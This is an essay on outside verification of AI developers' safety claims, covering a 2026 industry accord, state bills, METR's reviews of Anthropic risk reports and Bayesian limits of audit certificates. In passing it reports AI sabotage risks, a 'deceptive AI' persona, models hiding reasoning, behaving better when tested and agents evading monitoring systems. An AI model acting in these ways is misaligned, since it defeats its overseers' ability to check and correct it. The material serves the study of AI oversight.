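On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an agreement that goes a little further than separate contracts. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls" and bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A committee of the company's own board would evaluate the auditors' reports. The auditors would also assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back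 data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

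Six competitors have publicly committed to outside auditors, which is useful. But each company hires its own auditor and receives the report, an arrangement that failed with credit ratings. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this kind of self-regulation could devalue independent verification.

An audit of controls also has a different purpose from a verification committee's review, which would check whether the developer had reported its results fairly. The invented developer's auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring team, release procedure and alarms were all working well, even if the developer had published a manipulation rate of 3% without mentioning that better prompts give 9%.

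The companies face no stated penalty if they miss a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text allows for later legislation, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start. Trump talked about appointing around ten people to oversee the effort. These people could be more independent than auditors the companies hire, depending on who chose them and whether they could speak publicly.

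The accord is at least public, unlike an earlier American scheme for reviewing models. In June, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release their most advanced models widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Forlini (2026) reported that two months later the White House reviewed a draft with several companies but had no plans to publish it. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release it.

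A government may have good reasons to keep individual results secret, but secrecy about the framework is much harder to justify. Unless the framework is published, outsiders can't know which questions the reviewers asked. If a developer then announced that its model had passed, readers could interpret that result no better than the result of an unexplained company test.

### State laws and federal bills

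American states have started to write outside verification into law. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the laws and bills as of October 2026:

| Law or bill | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, on catastrophic risk, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Lets evaluators earn an official designation, but no developer has to use them |
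| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved organisations, which companies may use voluntarily |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence that the state could withdraw |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Would have licensed organisations audit frontier models twice a year |
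| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require very large frontier developers to undergo assessment twice a year |

Illinois has the only enacted law that requires developers to admit outside auditors. These auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but no agency is responsible for deciding who qualifies. California has an agency to approve evaluators but does not require developers to hire one. A state that combined the two approaches would have most of what a verification committee needs, but it would still have to decide who assigns evaluators to companies.

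The Connecticut pilot instead rewards companies that pass verification by letting them use the result as supporting evidence if they are sued. This may persuade developers to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them, since a weak certificate could help in court as much as a strong one. To counter this, the state would have to choose the verifier, or at least let the plaintiff see how thorough the check was.

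The federal draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of deliberate misconduct. Without some protection, a rich developer could silence a small evaluator by threatening to sue. But complete protection would give careless evaluators little to fear and deprive outsiders of one way to find out what went wrong. Lawsuits revealed much of what the public knows about the Vioxx committee. A better rule would protect evaluators from lawsuits over honest findings but still let a court order them to produce their records.

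The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for national oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The Department of Commerce would license the organisations that carry out assessments.

A law can require an audit without specifying what the auditor may see. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator ask for the evidence it needs and that an oversight body check that the request is reasonable. If the company refused, it would have to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. Regulators and courts would see it if the company had to correct something, and the public would get a shorter statement.

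Their most useful rule would let the evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a proper result, so a company couldn't pass by withholding files. A buyer or regulator could treat that result as a failure if the question mattered enough.

### Testing in classified rooms

Governments already do a form of private verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from several parts of the government can take part in the evaluations.

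Some of this work can happen in classified settings, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessors especially helpful there, because a developer may lack the necessary data or expertise. If the answers to a test about nuclear weapons are state secrets, the developer can't write the answer key. The government may then have to keep part of the test secret from both the developer and the public.

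A professor with a confidentiality agreement couldn't replace this kind of testing. But outsiders can't use the number of evaluations CAISI has completed to judge which claims held up. For each evaluation, CAISI could publish the question, the model version and a sentence on whether the evidence supported the developer's claim. A few committee members who have security clearances and work for neither CAISI nor the developer could read the classified file and check that sentence.

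A government that appoints the committee would have interests of its own. JBizNews reports that CAISI renegotiated its agreements to fit directions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan. Trump wants companies to build data centres quickly, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. A government-appointed committee would therefore need protection from politicians, such as fixed terms and a budget that they couldn't cut after an unwelcome finding, even though none of this shows that officials have softened a test result. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-governmental oversight body might be safer from political changes and could pay experts more than government salary limits allow.

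### Should the committee be able to stop a release?

Rosenbacke and colleagues don't consider publishing a warning a form of control. They point out that at most AI laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. They would first have companies publish who makes each important decision, then use contracts to give an outsider the power to stop a system, and finally put the arrangement into law. They note that banking supervision developed similarly, starting as an agreement among the banks and later becoming binding.

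Kalkar and colleagues would treat an evaluator's findings as evidence and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do about them.

For a verification committee, the separation makes more sense. Under the four-vote rule in the earlier example, the committee would fail to confirm about a quarter of true claims. That is acceptable if "not confirmed" only means that readers should be cautious. If that result automatically blocked a release, developers would dispute every definition and every member, and the committee would feel pressure to confirm claims it doubted. A regulator with the power to delay a release could instead consider the certificate alongside other evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

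The conditions for using that power matter as much as who holds it. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A model that manipulated 9% of its users would probably not qualify, no matter how many of them lost their savings.

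In such cases, customers may have more influence than regulators. A hospital or government department could refuse to buy a model unless its developer accepted a committee chosen by someone else, gave the committee the evidence it requested, and let it publish the result. This requires no new law, so developers that refuse could start losing sales well before the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

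## What has happened when outsiders judged AI risk on confidential evidence?

In August 2025 METR began an official review of a confidential risk report by Anthropic, although no law required either to take part. It has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's claims, assessed AI agents at four companies, and spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research is moving. METR sometimes caught a mistake that outsiders could hardly have found in public documents. At other times it published a conclusion but had to withhold most of the evidence.

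### The 2025 sabotage review

In its report, Anthropic assessed whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, couldn't dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and seemed unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

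METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked Anthropic's report over about ten weeks. METR read the full draft, a critique by an internal team at Anthropic, and samples from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had directly penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about misbehaviour. The public can read the list but not Anthropic's answers. METR followed up on five points:

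| What METR asked about | What it learned |
|---|---|
| The accuracy of the systems that monitor the model | Anthropic shared evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model | Anthropic shared evidence about the persona and how it had dealt with it |
| The growth in computing between models | Anthropic explained its method, but METR couldn't verify the figures |
| Training that could make the model's written reasoning less revealing | Anthropic first called the amount negligible, then found that it might not have been |
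| Whistleblowing about the report or the documents it relied on | Anthropic had received no reports of broken safety rules related to sabotage |

The question about training mattered most. If a company penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. Anthropic first gave a reassuring answer. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again and had to revise parts of its report. METR's access therefore helped uncover something Anthropic didn't already know.

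METR's main remaining disagreement was on the same subject. It thought Opus 4 could in theory misbehave out of something like instinct, without writing down a plan that a monitor could catch. METR considered this unlikely in such a limited model and still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

Most of the review's effect is invisible in the final documents. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of those 12 are new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. The final report is better as a result, but its readers can't tell from it how weak the first draft was.

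The redactions were small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data. METR thought all of them were justified, but it asked Anthropic to tell readers more about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models, and Anthropic added a short description. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but changed nothing.

The review's weakness was its reliance on Anthropic's good faith. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR managed to interview only one person before publication. If one in five relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would admit it, one interview would have a 20% chance of exposing the lie, and ten interviews would have about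 an 89% chance. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

There is no sign that Anthropic was trying to deceive the reviewers. It volunteered for the review and corrected an answer even though the correction weakened its own case, which a deceptive company probably would not have done. But this is a reason to trust Anthropic in this instance, and the procedure would have given much less protection if the company had been dishonest.

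### A true conclusion with poor support

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it pointed to some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed and suspected that there was more. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

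That evidence is sensible to use, but anyone could have seen it, and it didn't exist before the release. A committee that had to decide before the model went on sale would have had only the confidential evidence, which METR found less convincing.

METR's review of May 8, 2026 covered Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but didn't think the report adequately supported it.

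Much of the argument rested on a survey of Anthropic's staff about using the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can make a result look unanimous when it isn't. Ordinary readers were unlikely to spot the error because Anthropic had published only a summary.

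METR wrote that if it had relied solely on Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic's supporters could therefore accurately say that METR agrees the risk is very low, and critics could accurately say that it finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A committee's certificate would need to state both findings in the same sentence to prevent such selective quotation.

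METR handled the revisions better than it had in 2025. Anthropic planned to improve the report, so METR published separate reviews of the original and the expected new version, and told readers to prefer the review of the original. This gave outsiders a record of what Anthropic initially thought was good enough.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows that a developer can withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report, which a rule about redactions would miss. The February report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on material that Anthropic hadn't published, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have left this material out. A statement that "no redactions were made" may therefore be true even when readers can check almost nothing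 in the report.

### Four companies at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered four companies instead of one, and METR chose the question instead of responding to a developer's argument. The assessment period ran from February 16 to March 16. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could use, and METR wrote a single public report.

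None of the four companies could block that report. METR reasonably called this a meaningful improvement, since under some earlier arrangements companies had to approve its evaluation reports before publication. METR also assessed each company's use of AI over a period, rather than a single model before its release, which matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

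The companies still had a good deal of influence. METR admitted that its need for good relations with them had shaped some of its choices. It also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

METR disclosed more about its own compromises than most evaluators would have, which helps readers interpret the report. Because METR left out some unflattering claims and avoided comparisons, the absence of a criticism is only weak evidence that METR had none, and readers can't use the report to decide which of the four companies was the most careful.

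Some of the private evidence came from a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee had initiated. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had also found vulnerabilities in a three-week test of OpenAI's system.

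These tests are probably the easiest kind of confidential work to trust. If METR claims that an agent could evade a monitor in a certain way, the company's engineers can try it themselves. Members of the public can't run that check, but they can believe the flaw was real without sharing METR's opinions about AI risk. Estimating the speed of a company's research depends far more on judgement.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

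In its May review, METR had also complained that Anthropic overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, long before it did all the research itself. Six months later, METR published an estimate of how much AI had sped up research.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29. METR's staff put in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

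METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. So it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. If those scores had been wrong, METR might have unknowingly repeated the error.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score had risen before and after October 2025:

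| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| The index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The index, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is less informative than it looks because it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. METR's results also changed with its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and it thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress at the earlier rate in a single year.

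METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to do well on benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would mean that the doubling was partly an illusion. METR also noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase.

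Estimating how much of the acceleration was due to AI was even harder. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

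In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The October average was about 12 times. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR was right to do so, because a programmer who writes code twelve times faster may still wait three weeks for a training run, and people who like a new tool may overestimate how much time it saves them.

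The private data helped most with the models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

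Whatever outsiders think of METR's final estimate, they could not have discovered this trend on their own, because the company had the scores. An evaluator with no financial stake in the answer plotted the scores and published the trend.

### What readers had to take on trust

The benchmark analysis was the part METR could explain in public. METR had also seen data on how Anthropic trains its models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

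METR says its table of important evidence and the shorter notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This helps readers see where something is missing, but they can't tell from a description of a missing document whether the evidence in it supported those conclusions.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. A bottleneck might be a shortage of chips, or experiments that take just as long however quickly someone writes the code. If there is none, governments may have little time to prepare. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so this finding is harder for readers to check than the benchmark trend, though it may matter more.

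People also interpret such gaps according to what they already believe. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case for acceleration. That may be so, but METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A sceptic could just as well suppose that the full evidence would make the estimate look less reliable, and neither side can show that the other is wrong.

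Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could be useful to other laboratories. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

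Mowshowitz writes that the estimate still led many people to expect faster progress. He quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

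News coverage conveyed the headline number better than its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports in its summary that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate was about tasks with clear answers, and METR had said that 1.3 would not be surprising. Most people will hear only the short version of any finding like this, so an evaluator should probably write the short version itself and include the most important qualification.

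### Two versions of the August report

During the same visit, METR read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version was already out by then, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised it on August 14. According to that summary, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, and AI was speeding up research significantly, though not yet doubling its speed.

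In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below a factor of two, but it thought a higher figure was plausible. Someone who read only the public report would wrongly think that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling.

The public wording kept the more reassuring part of the estimate and left out the uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had privately put the chance that the true factor was above two at 30%. "Our best estimate is slightly below two" would then be a fair summary, but "not yet by a factor of 2" would have a 30% chance of being false.

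METR's calculation of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, mentioned earlier, made the public wording look even worse. A tiny error in the data could move that figure above two. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so the public wording did not hide an emergency. But Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and an early warning is not much use if the public learns about it months late.

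The usual reasons for secrecy don't explain the change. Evidence about how Anthropic speeds up its research might help a competitor, but admitting that the speed-up could be above two wouldn't reveal how it was achieved. Anthropic had already published its view that the figure was below two. The company may have shortened a complicated passage without thinking hard about what was lost. Even so, it took an outsider with both documents to notice, and the public had the misleading wording for about twelve weeks.

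Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

METR's November estimate and the August figure measure different things, so the November estimate doesn't prove that the August figure was too low. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared the current rate of improvement with the rate before October 2025, whatever had caused the change.

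The two can be roughly related. If the earlier rate is 1, the present rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then Anthropic's rate would be 1.2 without the additional help, and that help has raised the rate by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. But AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so its full effect is larger than 1.7 and could be just below two or well above it. The complaint about the August report therefore rests on Anthropic's own private wording and figures, which are stronger evidence than METR's estimate.

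### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say what information was involved or publicly name the organisation.

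Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

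The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never finished removing it after she asked them to.

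Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but he might still have sent it something that OpenAI's procedures didn't allow. OpenAI might also have enforced a vague rule unusually strictly against people who had become inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell without the messages and the written policy, which they don't have. The three cases may also have different explanations, since Wang's involves an email account and has no obvious connection to METR.

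A verification committee could help with this dispute. Its members could read the messages in private and report whether Korbak had sent METR anything that a written rule forbade at the time. They wouldn't have to judge OpenAI's motives or reveal the messages' contents.

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI kept working with METR, which became one of its embedded assessors in November. It is harder to say whether outsiders got less access than they would have otherwise.

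The letter also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their fear could weaken an assessment even if the evaluator's formal access stayed the same. Anthropic's mistaken answer in 2025 came to light because METR asked for details and the company looked again. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may give only the official answer, and the evaluator may never learn there was more to ask. A developer could reduce this risk by giving each contact person a written list of what they may share and agreeing to put any later complaint about it in writing.

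## How much should a certificate change an outsider's mind?

Readers of METR's November report had to decide how far to trust a conclusion without seeing most of the evidence. Readers of a verification committee's certificates would face the same problem every time. They could use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much a certificate should change their minds.

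If developers make 200 claims and half are true, a reader who knows nothing else should give each claim a 50% chance of being true. Suppose an honest committee checks them all and certifies 95 of the 100 true claims and, by mistake, 10 of the 100 false ones. Of the 105 certified claims, 95 are true, so a certificate should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 90%.

The rule is easier to apply with odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Then

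odds after = odds before × (chance of a certificate if the claim is true / chance of a certificate if it is false)

A certificate from this committee multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 95/10, or 9.5. A sceptic who starts at 20% should end at 70%, and an optimist who starts at 90% should end at 99%, so the two may trust the committee equally and still disagree about the claim.

A refusal should change a reader's mind more than a certificate does. The committee withholds its certificate from 5 of the 100 true claims and 90 of the false ones, so a reader who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should lower that to about 5% after a refusal.

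These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for an AI committee. But the calculation shows which of a committee's weaknesses most reduce how much its certificate should change an outsider's mind.

### A committee that certifies anything

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the committee certifies whatever the developer gives it, either because its members fear losing their access or because the developer gave honest members doctored files. The effect for the reader is the same in both cases. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on how people should combine reports from unreliable sources, calls a source a "randomizer" if it is equally likely to report a claim whether the claim is true or false. A randomizer's report should not change the reader's belief.

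The committee now certifies 20 of the 100 true claims automatically and 76 of the other 80, for a total of 96. It also certifies 20 of the 100 false claims automatically and 8 of the other 80, for a total of 28. So 96 of the 124 certified claims are true, and a certificate should raise the reader's confidence in a claim only to 77%.

Better checking can't do much about this. Call the chance of capture c, and let t and f be the shares of true and false claims that the committee certifies when it is honest. The certificate multiplies the odds by

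(c + (1 − c) × t) / (c + (1 − c) × f)

The top of the ratio is at most 1 and the bottom is at least c, so the certificate can never multiply the odds by more than 1/c, even if the honest committee never makes a mistake.

| Chance of capture | Most that a certificate can multiply the odds | Reader at 50% moves to, with perfect checking | With the 95% and 10% rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 64% |
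| 20% | 5 | 83% | 77% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% | 83% |
| 5% | 20 | 95% | 87% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 90% |

Requiring four of five members to agree may barely change how much a certificate should move an outsider. If members err independently, which is an optimistic assumption, this rule confirms 74% of true claims and 0.7% of false ones. A certificate from a committee that was certainly honest would then multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 110. With a 20% chance that the committee is captured, the certificate multiplies them by only 3.8, and the reader ends up 79% confident in the claim, compared with 77% under the original, less careful committee. Halving the chance of capture would raise the original committee's figure to 83%. A committee with money to spare should probably spend it on independence before hiring more readers.

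A captured committee never refuses to certify a result, so any refusal must come from an honest committee, and the reader's confidence in the result should still fall to 5%. A developer that picks and pays its own committee therefore gets weaker certificates without reducing the damage from a refusal.

### From a certified claim to a safe model

A certificate covers one claim about one test, while the public mostly wants to know whether the model is safe. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examined risk estimates for particle physics experiments, points out that a risk assessment gives only the probability of a disaster assuming its main argument is correct. If a reader doubts that an AI model playing the user behaves like a real user, even a perfect certificate for the 3% manipulation rate does not reduce that doubt.

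Doubts about individual claims add up quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Being 95% confident in that part's conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each claim and piece of evidence beneath it. Suppose an argument rests on seven claims, and seven certificates bring confidence in each claim to 90%. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all seven claims are true is about one half.

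The doubts may well be related. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, as Apollo Research (2026) warns it might, every step of the argument that relies on test results becomes doubtful at the same time.

### Certificates that never appear

If a developer can withdraw quietly when it expects a refusal, the public loses its most informative evidence, which is that the developer applied and got no certificate. Suppose half of all developers submit their claims, whether or not the claims are true. A reader who starts out 50% confident in a claim should drop to 5% on learning that the developer submitted it and got no certificate. A reader who knows only that no certificate exists should drop only to 36%, because the developer may never have applied.

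People sometimes hold it against a seller when it doesn't disclose a result. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) reports a market experiment in which sellers could have their products certified. When neither seller disclosed a result, buyers in the lower-quality market bought less often than buyers for whom certification was never available. In the higher-quality market, purchase rates stayed above 90% whatever the sellers disclosed. A developer with a good reputation might also lose little by withholding a result.

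Silent exits also make published certificates harder to trust, because outsiders learn that a committee is honest by seeing it refuse claims. Suppose nine in ten submitted claims are true. An honest committee would certify about 86% of submissions and would have a 23% chance of certifying ten in a row. A reader who saw ten certificates and no refusals should raise their estimate of the chance of capture from 20% to about 52%. A single refusal would lower that estimate to zero.

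If failed claims are never made public, every committee will show an unbroken run of certificates, whether or not it has been captured. The run therefore gives the reader no reason to revise the assumed 20% chance of capture, however well the committee works.

### A choice among committees

A developer that can approach several committees and publish only a success weakens the evidence even if every committee is honest. The table shows where a reader who starts at 50% should end up after seeing one certificate, if the developer was free to keep trying and the committees' errors are independent:

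| Committees willing to look | All certainly honest | Each with a 20% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 77% |
| 2 | 84% | 67% |
| 3 | 79% | 61% |
| 5 | 71% | 55% |

With five doubtful committees on offer, a certificate is hardly worth reading.

Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled how sellers shopped for credit ratings before 2008. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, but the published ratings are too high because sellers publish only the best one they receive. More competition among agencies makes this worse.

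Shopping for a favorable rating helps only if credit rating agencies disagree, which they do more often about complicated assets. Committees that recount 12 manipulative conversations in 400 should nearly always get the same answer, so a developer would gain little by trying another committee. Committees could easily disagree about whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model manipulate people, so a certificate on that question needs much more protection from shopping.

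Skreta and Veldkamp also considered letting investors commission the ratings. This reduces the bias but could destroy the market for information. A hospital that commissioned a certificate for an AI model might have a similar problem, since every other hospital could read the result without paying.

Popularity isn't a reliable sign of quality either. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) models a market in which ratings that carry little information can remain expensive and widely used. The paper gives the example of ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters and are often criticised for disagreeing with one another.

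### When a second committee helps

Two certificates from independent committees are much better than one. If each committee has its own 20% chance of capture, each multiplies the odds by 3.4, and together they take a reader from 50% to 92%. But the committees may share a problem:

| What the two committees share | Reader at 50% moves to |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% |
| A 20% chance that the developer doctored the files for both | 82% |
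| The doctored files and every mistake in reading them | 77% |

In the last case the second committee adds nothing.

Adding more committees can even lower the reader's confidence. Suppose ten committees read the same files and all certify the claim. If the files were honest and the claim true, all ten would certify it only about 60% of the time, since each committee rejects one true claim in twenty. If the files were doctored, all ten would always certify it. Unanimous agreement therefore starts to suggest doctoring, and the reader's confidence falls back to 77%.

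*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same effect in police line-ups. It assumes that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Under that assumption, no number of unanimous witnesses can make anyone 95% sure that the suspect is guilty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper notes that under ancient Jewish law, a court that unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit.

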